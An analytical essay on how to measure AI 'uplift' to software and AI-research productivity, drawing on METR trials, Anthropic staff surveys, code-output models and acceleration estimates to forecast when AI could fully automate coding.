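Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work a person would do if AI didn't exist. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster it makes the work they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable AI makes their output, allowing for the change in which tasks they do.

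METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Without AI, each takes an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33x. Her new day's work would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5x.

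Uplift in value has to lie between the two. With AI she could do her old mix of work and get through a third more of it, which would be worth 1.33 times as much as the old day. She prefers the new mix, so it must be worth at least that. Without AI, she could get through two-thirds of the new day's work in eight hours. She preferred four of each, so the old day must have been worth at least two-thirds of the new one, which means that the new day is worth at most 1.5 times the old. Therefore

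uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

To get an exact figure for value, one has to say how well pull requests make up for documents. METR uses √(documents × pull requests), which gives √32/√16, or 1.41x. The range is narrow here because AI only doubles her speed. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the three quantities spread out:

| | Pull requests 2x faster | Pull requests 5x faster |
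|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Uplift in value | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5x | 3x |

(The 1.67x and 2.24x also appeared in the earlier calculation of researcher uplift, which likewise made half of someone's work five times faster.)

The gap between how much AI speeds up tasks and how much value it adds grows as AI improves, because people take on work they would never have considered before. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". An engineer who has AI build an elaborate dashboard in an hour, when it would have taken two weeks by hand, has an enormous uplift on that task, but she has gained very little if nobody much needed the dashboard. People seem to notice the difference. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3x faster but producing only 1.4x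 to 2x as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

The ordering assumes that doubling all output doubles its value, and that people choose the most valuable mix of work available. The second assumption is doubtful because people choose based on how much time they think AI saves them, which the developers in the 2025 trial badly misjudged. Someone who shifts their time to tasks where AI only seems to save time could have less uplift on new tasks than on old ones.

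Value is the quantity that matters for forecasting AI progress, but METR's trials don't measure it directly. METR thinks the tasks in its trials were probably somewhere between the old mix and the new one. In the follow-up, developers held back the tasks that best suited AI, which would push the mix towards the old one. This is another reason the follow-up may understate the gain in value.

### Substitutes for the trial

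Trials also get more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay someone to do the tasks without AI. At $50 an hour, the 20-hour task costs $1,000 without AI and $100 with it. METR and others have therefore looked for ways to estimate uplift without making anyone give up AI.

One way to measure uplift is to analyze transcripts of sessions with coding agents. In a research note for METR (2026), Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. Deng divided that by the time the staff actually spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

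Deng rightly treats these figures as a soft upper bound. They cover only the new tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code. If someone codes with AI for four hours at 4x and spends the other four hours in meetings, their uplift for the day is 2.5x. The transcripts also include work that wouldn't have been done without AI. In a sample of eight pieces of one staff member's work, it made up about 47% of the estimated time the sample would have taken without AI. If all of that extra work was worthless, a measured uplift of 4x would fall to about 2.1x.

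The time estimates are rough. Deng compared 34 of them with estimates by METR staff, and they were typically within a factor of two or three, more often too high than too low. Unlike the trials, this method can handle people running several agents at once, because it counts each ten-minute window only once. The person with the highest factor was running at least 2.3 agents at a time on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Some of that person's 13x may be real output that a trial timing one task at a time would have missed, and some may come from Cadillac tasks.

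Epoch AI used AI models in a similar way to estimate how much engineering time went into the code of OpenAI's Codex. It too describes the implied uplift as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

Researchers can instead give everyone the same task. This stops people from holding tasks back, but the result depends on which task the researchers pick. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. Those with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8x. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot measured the gain from one model to the next but not the total uplift. The task also had a clear numerical score, and AI tends to do best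 on work like that.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a standard set of tasks, for example 50, with an estimate of how long each would take a person without AI. Engineers would then do the tasks with each new model, at around $10,000 per model. The main weakness is that the time estimates may be wrong. If a basic JavaScript interpreter really takes 50 hours by hand instead of the estimated 80, the measured uplift on that task will be 1.6 times too high. But as with errors in the human times behind METR's horizons, such errors would distort the level of measured uplift much more than its trend.

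A trial could also assign AI to people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses it for everything or for nothing. This would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks that they don't want to risk doing without AI. However, METR expects that even more developers would refuse to take part and that the results would be noisier. It is also considering shorter trials with better pay.

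### From single readings to a trend

Despite their problems, trials are the only one of these methods that has timed people on their own work both with and without AI. They are the best available evidence of how much AI helped a particular group of people at a particular time. But forecasters also need to know how fast uplift is growing, which the two trials can't show.

The usual formula uses the doubling time of uplift minus 1. In the first trial, uplift minus 1 was −0.16, which stays negative however many times it doubles. In the follow-up, the excess over 1 differs by a factor of five between 1.04x and 1.2x, or 2.3 doublings. At five months per doubling, Kokotajlo's median estimate, that moves the forecast date by about a year. The lower ends of both intervals are below 1x, where the formula gives no date.

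The ten returning developers come closest to a repeated measurement, but the pay had fallen by two-thirds, they had chosen different tasks, and some were now using agents in parallel. Both trials also studied open-source developers, whereas the forecasts are about programmers at AI companies, who may use AI quite differently.

Running the same trial every six months might not show how fast uplift is growing, because selection bias gets worse as AI gets better. Suppose true uplift rises from 1.5x to 2x to 3x over three trials, so that the excess over 1x doubles each time. If every trial measured 40% of the excess, the results would be 1.2x, 1.4x and 1.8x, and a forecaster would get the right doubling time. But if developers held back more and more of the tasks AI helps with most, and the measured share fell from 40% to 20% to 10%, all three trials would show 1.2x and the forecaster would conclude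 that uplift had stopped growing.

Kokotajlo therefore uses the follow-up only to set a rough lower bound of 1.04x on current coding uplift, his starting point. His own median is 2x, according to the AI Futures Project. He bases the growth rate mainly on self-reports from Anthropic's employees.

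## Estimating uplift inside AI companies

Forecasters estimate uplift among staff at AI companies indirectly, from what employees say about their own productivity, how much code they produce, and how fast the company's models improve. Anthropic is the best-documented case.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has repeatedly asked employees how much its models raise their productivity. The answers have risen almost tenfold in about a year.

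| Model | Reported uplift | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (autumn 2025) | 1.25x | heavy users |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 2x (median) | staff |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 4x | staff |
| Claude Mythos 5 (mid-2026) | about 6x | staff |
| Strongest internal model (October 2026) | about 12x | users of that model |

The last figure is the least formal, because it comes from interviews and quick polls on the company's Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that, which is the 6x in the table.

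The rows therefore don't come from one survey repeated five times. The people with access to the newest model may be the ones who gain most from it, so part of the rise could reflect differences in who answered.

METR had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey in it was little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). It objected to the sample size, the framing and how fine-grained the questions were, and cited its own research showing that people calibrate such answers badly. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their own speed with AI by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce 12x to 8x, which is still very large. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as AI takes over more of the work and people have less recent experience of working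 without it.

It is also unclear what the employees meant. Anthropic said it took the 4x figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model. Redwood Research questioned what the figure meant, and thought it very unlikely to be true if it meant researcher uplift by the test described earlier.

A more natural way to answer is to guess how long this week's work would have taken without AI. That gives uplift on new tasks, which is higher than uplift in value. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes her coding 23 times faster, this week's work would have taken 12 times as long without it. By the Cobb–Douglas formula from earlier, the value of her output rises by a factor of √23, or about 4.8. Her honest answer of 12x would be more than double her uplift in value to the company.

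According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the October surveys very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. The surveys are decent evidence that staff find each new model more useful than the last, but their estimates of uplift could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

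### From lines of code to research output

Code output can be measured rather than guessed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years, but added that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, Kwa tried to estimate the true gain.

He starts with the Cobb–Douglas formula from earlier, researcher uplift = M^β, where M is the factor by which code output rises and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is √8, or 2.83x. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job.

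The formula fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. A lower σ would make extra code less useful without more of the other work. Nobody knows the value of σ for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a formula that allows any value (CES, for constant elasticity of substitution):

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is coding uplift, measured per hour of coding. Anthropic didn't publish g, but if researchers divide their time sensibly, g and the published figure are related:

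M = g^σ / uplift^(σ−1)

For each σ, Kwa could therefore find the g that produces eight times as much code, and from it the uplift.

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Uplift, shown in the last column, stays near 2.8x because two effects cancel. If extra code is worth little without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so code output can have risen eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast. This frees most of their former coding time for other work. If extra code is worth a lot, they will code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough to raise output eightfold.

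The same reasoning rules out a fixed mix of tasks (σ = 0). With a fixed mix and half her time spent coding, a researcher's uplift can't exceed 2x, so she can at most double her code output. Kwa also finds it implausible that coding is more than 23 times faster or takes up less than 17% of people's time. Ruling out those values would put σ at 0.5 or above. This favours the flexible mix in the earlier calculation of researcher uplift, where fixed and flexible mixes gave quite different results.

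Kwa points out that the cancellation is partly a coincidence. It works best when M is close to e² (about 7.4) and fails at higher values. If code output had risen 40-fold, the same formulas would give 3.6x at σ = 0.5 and 11x at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less informative as AI writes more code.

The result is also much more sensitive to β than to σ. Kwa holds β at 0.5 throughout, but the Cobb–Douglas formula gives 1.9x with β = 0.3 and 4.3x with β = 0.7.

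The estimates so far assume that a line of code written today is worth as much as one written before AI, which is doubtful for several reasons. One is that AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, than with code where a mistake would ruin a large training run. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two before AI, they now write low-stakes code 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, and researcher uplift falls to 2.5x. Other plausible splits give an uplift of 2.3x to 2.7x.

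AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If that ratio applies to Anthropic, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x.

He doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and its style has not changed much since, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 should be real. This argument is sound for the growth since late 2025, but it gives little indication of how much of the first 2.5x was padding.

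Low-value code, written for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, could lower the estimate as much as verbosity does. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Suppose a researcher goes from writing 100 lines a day to 800, where 300 are as useful as her old code and the other 500 are for tools worth a tenth as much per line. Her 800 lines are worth 350 of the old ones, so her uplift is √3.5, or about 1.9x.

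If people choose sensibly what to work on, the value of such code can only be so low. Someone who gets a 25-fold speed-up on a dashboard must expect its code to be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code, or she would do better to write core code by hand. But Kwa suspects that programming with AI is more fun than programming used to be, and that people do more of it than their research needs.

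Other factors could raise the estimate. For example, if AI makes the non-coding half of the job even 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5x, and probably over 2x, though others at METR disagree. An estimate below 2x is easier to reach than he suggests, because a β of 0.3 alone produces one. Still, code output gives a narrower range of estimates than the surveys do, and anyone who disputes the result has to say which assumption is wrong.

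### How fast Anthropic's models improve

The third approach is to infer uplift from how quickly the company's models are improving. If AI is speeding up research a lot, the models should be improving faster than they used to.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, draws on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. During that time, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, headcounts, internal surveys, code statistics and records of how efficient its algorithms had become. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

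The main public result comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had estimated 1.7x in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

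METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

It gives several reasons why the estimate could be too high. The AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, where AI companies can train most effectively. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes this narrow progress from progress on broader, economically valuable tasks, because AI could improve much more on research benchmarks than elsewhere. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was a quarter faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9x estimate falls to 1.5x.

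However, METR says that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world impact.

Lewis's objection about equal units also applies here. He suspected that a change of benchmarks explained part of the ECI's speed-up. The AECI's benchmarks are mostly internal, so outsiders can't check whether it has the same problem.

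METR has some protection against this because it didn't rely on the AECI alone. It also saw internal measures of algorithmic efficiency, and it says the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling. METR submitted about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that the public must now rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to interpret much of the removed material.

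Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

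According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR therefore doesn't appear to have been confirming what it already believed. Because the result was surprising and METR had good access, it deserves some weight even though METR can't show all its evidence.

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions once progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock market filing just before METR's report, the company said it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

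### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Faster progress is evidence of uplift only if AI caused it. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x.

METR is confident that training compute, at least, did not start growing faster. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it did so in the earlier period too, so this isn't enough to explain the change. Compute that triples every year can sustain the old pace, but a faster pace requires something that has itself sped up.

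Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have caused the faster pace in late 2025, and METR thinks such causes probably played a large role then. But according to Rodriguez's summary of the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they don't explain why the faster pace has lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and that models have made few fully autonomous contributions so far. The rest of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted, so this number is much harder to assess than the 1.9x.

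The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest instead that growing inputs explain much of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that other sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. Sceptics objected that the public report lacked empirical rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

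The most specific version concerns compute used for experiments rather than for training finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more chips to test their ideas. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for this.

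In Redwood Research's formula, the speed of algorithmic research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI triples the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic triples its experiment compute relative to the old trend to keep up. Research then goes three times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, which is about 40% of the increase in speed. The extra compute alone would have produced about 30% of the increase, and the rest comes from the two rising together.

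How to credit that remainder and the compute itself is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had enabled its researchers to use them, AI caused the purchase, and it is reasonable to give AI a high share of the credit. If Anthropic would have bought them anyway, the chips should be counted separately. So METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure of less than half could both be right about the same events.

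The two explanations still imply different forecasts. Better AI can keep raising effective labour, but a company can't keep tripling its experiment compute relative to trend, because it will run out of money and chips. If compute caused much of the acceleration in 2026, the acceleration should be harder to sustain. METR's published finding covers training compute, so it doesn't answer Tadepalli's argument. An outsider would need Anthropic's figures for experiment compute to answer it. The compute explanation also leaves AI a substantial role, and mainly lowers the researcher uplift that the acceleration implies.

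### From faster progress back to researcher uplift

To compare METR's result with the surveys and the code data, a forecaster has to convert progress acceleration into labour uplift, the factor by which researchers' effective work has risen. Published estimates of the labour uplift that corresponds to a doubling of the pace of progress range from about 3.5x to 10x.

The lower figure comes from Greenblatt's exponents, as Kwa applies them. If compute is unchanged, research speed is proportional to labour^0.55, so doubling that speed requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5x.

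The higher one is from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Researchers improve algorithms, but AI capabilities also depend on training compute, which grows no faster than before. To double overall progress, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
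2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiment compute. If the two matter about equally, labour has an exponent of 0.5, and the required uplift is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. That gives 4x to 9x.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks it may need to be about 10x.

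Cotra's first step accounts for much of the difference between Kwa's 3.5x and her 10x. An uplift of 3.5x is enough to double the speed of algorithmic research, but overall progress would speed up by less. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research guesses, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. With the same exponent of 0.55, that requires an uplift of 5.3x. The choice of exponent matters less, since replacing 0.55 with Cotra's 0.5 raises the uplift only from 5.3x to 6.3x. Her third step raises it to 10x.

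That third step is the least familiar. Imagine that each year's worth of algorithmic progress, at the old pace, makes the next improvements take 1.6 times as much labour. Normally, hiring and new chips make up for this. But after eight months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have made 20 months' worth of progress, a year more than they otherwise would have. The next improvements are 1.6 times harder than hiring has allowed for, and the required uplift has risen from 6.3x to 10x. After another eight months it would be 16x. (The 1.6 is chosen to reproduce Cotra's result, and nobody has measured it.)

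Cotra is right to include this effect, because a formula for the speed of research at one moment leaves it out. Its size depends on how long AI has been speeding up Anthropic's research and how quickly new ideas are getting harder for the company to find. We can't determine either from public data, and Cotra describes her 10x figure as very uncertain.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters at least as much as the choice of formula. The table shows the labour uplift that different amounts of progress acceleration imply, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

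| Progress acceleration | Algorithms only, exponent 0.55 | Algorithms are two-thirds of progress, exponent 0.55 | Algorithms are two-thirds of progress, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.1x |
| 1.9x | 3.2x | 4.7x | 5.5x |
| 2x | 3.5x | 5.3x | 6.3x |
| 3x | 7.4x | 12x | 16x |

METR would not be surprised by values between 1.3x and 3x, and across that range each column varies by at least a factor of four and a half. The results also depend on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a contribution of about 1.7x, the three formulas give 2.7x, 3.8x and 4.3x. Extra experiment compute lowers the required uplift further. If researchers have twice as much compute as the old trend would have given them, they need an uplift of 2x instead of 3.5x to double the speed of algorithmic research.

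All of these conversions also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the possibility that the two inputs are complements, in which case a shortage of compute holds research back however much labour there is. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the speed of algorithmic research, so no amount of uplift could produce the 2.5x that a doubling of overall progress requires. Complementarity that strong is therefore unlikely if METR is right about the doubling and its cause, but it remains possible if experiment compute grew faster too.

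Cotra notes that her 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. The match is weaker support for her estimate than it seems, because the two numbers probably measure different things. Her 10x is a speed-up of everything a researcher does. The staff may have meant that their current work would have taken 12 times as long without AI, which under the earlier assumptions is equivalent to a speed-up of only 4.8x. Redwood Research's formula converts 4.8x into a progress acceleration of 1.9x, the same as METR's estimate.

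That agreement is no more reliable than Cotra's. It depends on the assumption that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If they spent 30%, the same 12x corresponds to 3.0x and implies a progress acceleration of only 1.5x.

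## From an uplift trend to a date

Estimates of current uplift at Anthropic run from about 2x to 12x, but a forecaster can get a usable date without choosing one. If AI's contribution doubles every five months, the forecast dates from the two ends of that range differ by 17 months. The growth rate matters more, and the evidence for it comes mostly from staff surveys.

The AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred anchor in summer 2026 because of disagreements over the required horizon and the shape of the horizon trend. The uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is also a guess, but the forecast date is less sensitive to that guess.

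### The three-parameter model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the milestone's value. The model needs only the current uplift, the doubling time and the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's medians were 2x, 5 months and 20x, so the excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19:

waiting time = 5 months × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

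Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

If current uplift is 1.2x, the excess starts at 0.2, the milestone is 6.6 doublings away, and the wait is 33 months. If uplift is 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring, the milestone is 2.7 doublings away and the wait is 13 months. The table adds Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04x and two other doubling times. The 8-month doubling time is a slow case for comparison.

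| Current coding uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | March 2029 | spring 2030 | July 2032 |
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The doubling time matters most when uplift is low, because more doublings remain. The dates in the left and right columns differ by a year if uplift is already 4x, and by more than three years if it is 1.04x.

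The 20x is lower than the uplift in the AI Futures Project's full model, which is 32x in the median case when the Automated Coder arrives. The three forecasters think 32x is a little high, because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. Using 32x instead of 20x would make the forecast date less than four months later.

A more basic problem is that uplift measures how much AI helps human programmers, while the milestone requires AI to work without them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post asked why any speed-up of human coders should show that a company could do without them. The reply was that AI is gradually taking on more of the coding until it can do all of it, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much is left.

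I think the reply is right about the direction, but it doesn't establish the number. Suppose AI instantly does 95% of a programmer's work and she does the rest, which gives an uplift of 20x. If AI could do the remaining 5%, even slowly or clumsily, the company could manage without her. If it can't, the company would still need her even if her uplift rose to 50x or 100x.

The same reader noted that the error could be in either direction, since managers might start handing work directly to AI well before uplift reaches 32x. Values from 5x to 100x, combined with Kokotajlo's other two numbers, would give dates from June 2027 to May 2029.

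### Getting a doubling time from surveys

Kokotajlo bases his growth rate on two of Anthropic's staff surveys, which gave an uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The excess over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months.

The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above the long-run trend in Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. The project wanted to know how uplift rises with capability, so it treated the model as if it had arrived when the long-run trend would have reached the model's score. This spreads the 3.6 doublings over about 12.5 months instead of seven. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time further, to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both had the impression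 that uplift was growing more slowly.

The first correction is sensible if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. But METR's November report found that the AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The correction stretches the period by almost the same factor, 1.8, so if the faster pace lasts, the two roughly cancel and uplift should double about every two months after all.

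Later surveys fit the longer doubling time better. Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported about 12x in October, seven months after the 4x result. The excess over 1x rose from 3 to 11, which is 1.9 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

### When a constant bias cancels out

Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift. The AI Futures Project argues that this doesn't much affect the doubling time unless the bias has been growing significantly. Whether the argument is right depends on what stays constant.

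If staff always report three times the true excess, the bias doesn't change the factor by which the excess grows. The reported 1.25x and 4x would really be 1.08x and 2x, but the excess would still have grown by a factor of 12. The bias does affect the starting point, so Kokotajlo was right to use other evidence as well when estimating current uplift.

If staff instead inflate the whole uplift figure by a constant 20%, the bias doesn't cancel. The true values would then be 1.04x and 3.33x, so the excess over 1x grew by a factor of 56 and doubled every 1.2 months rather than every two months. Dividing the 1.25x by 1.5, the overestimate found in METR's early-2025 trial, gives 0.83x, which is a slowdown, so no doubling time can be calculated.

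A growing bias makes uplift seem to rise faster than it does. Each doubling of the bias accounts for one of the measured doublings. If staff exaggerated the excess twice as much in the second survey as in the first, only 2.6 of the 3.6 doublings were real, and correcting for this raises the doubling time from 3.5 months to 4.9. That is almost exactly Kokotajlo's median, although he reached it differently.

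The bias probably grows, because people spend more and more of their time on work they would never have done by hand. The researcher from earlier spends half her time coding and reports how long her current work would have taken without AI. When her answer rises from 4x to 12x, the value of her output rises only from 2.6x to 4.8x. The excess over 1x doubles every 5.8 months when measured by value, compared with every 3.7 months when measured by her answers.

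Changes in who answers can distort the trend in either direction. The 1.25x was the median among people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x was a geometric mean across a different group. If ordinary staff would have said 1.15x in the first survey, uplift grew faster than the surveys suggest, with its excess over 1x doubling every 1.6 months. The October figure can make growth look too fast because it covers only users of the strongest model. If staff in general would have said 8x, the excess has doubled every 5.7 months since spring.

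### Uplift in the full model

The AI Futures Model doesn't need a target time horizon when it uses the uplift anchor, because one part of the model already predicts coding uplift at each level of capability.

That part has three adjustable features: the uplift today, the spread of difficulty across coding tasks, and the capability at which AI can do all of them. The spread matters because AI might master most tasks early and then take a long time over a few hard ones, or master nearly all of them at about the same time. The time-horizon method sets the third feature directly. With the uplift method, the third feature instead comes from fitting the model to today's doubling time.

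In this model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with an upper limit above 100%. If the limit were exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. With the higher limit, the share reaches 100% at a definite point. Uplift grows almost exponentially until AI gets close to that point, and then faster.

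The model also accounts for AI speeding up research and for changes in the growth of compute and staff, so its dates differ from the simple formula's. A reader who checked the AI Futures Project's website reported that Kokotajlo's uplift-anchored forecast had a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple formula's May 2028, and an 80% range of November 2026 to May 2031.

The trend could also slow before the milestone. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suggests that the obstacle may be unsound reasoning and failure to do what users want, rather than a lack of technical skill. These problems have already reduced uplift, so the past trend includes their effect. But if they are fixed more slowly than technical skill improves, they will limit uplift more as other obstacles disappear.

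### Revenue as an anchor

The project's third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters fit an exponential curve to that relationship, extend it, and guess how much the company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Because the curve follows the index instead of the calendar, a slowdown in building data centres, for example, also slows revenue growth in the model.

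The index was rising by 15 points a year in summer 2026, which would imply tenfold revenue growth each year. Anthropic has grown that fast for several years, but the forecasters expect its growth to slow and use medians of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year. If the milestone requires ten times today's revenue, the wait is 12 months at tenfold annual growth and 15 months at sixfold. If it requires a hundred times today's revenue, the waits are 24 and 31 months, respectively.

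Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it is much less closely tied to coding automation. A company can earn more without improving its models, by using more of its chips to serve customers or by raising its margins. Readers of the post added that competition could lower prices even as capabilities improve, and that trial projects and supplier-financed purchases could raise revenue without any gain in capabilities. There is also no obvious level of revenue at which a company stops needing programmers. For these reasons, the forecasters give uplift the most weight, and Kokotajlo gives it about half of the total.

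### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, covers AI research as a whole and has far fewer parts than the AI Futures Model. Its main forecast is that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by around 2032.

Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work in no time, and people do the rest at their old speed. Then

uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI does half the work, uplift is 2x, and if it does 99%, uplift is 100x. Kwa assumes that this share, f, follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again as it approaches 100%. Progress along the curve is easiest to measure using the logit of f, ln(f / (1 − f)), because it rises at a constant rate.

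In Kwa's example, AI had automated 20% of the work in early 2025 and 37.5% in early 2026, corresponding to uplifts of 1.25x and 1.6x. The logits are −1.39 and −0.51, so automation advanced by 0.88 logits in a year. The logit of 99% is 4.60, which is 5.1 logits further on. At 0.88 a year, that takes 5.8 years and leads to late 2031, close to the main forecast. (In the full model, f depends on effective compute, so the rate can change over time.)

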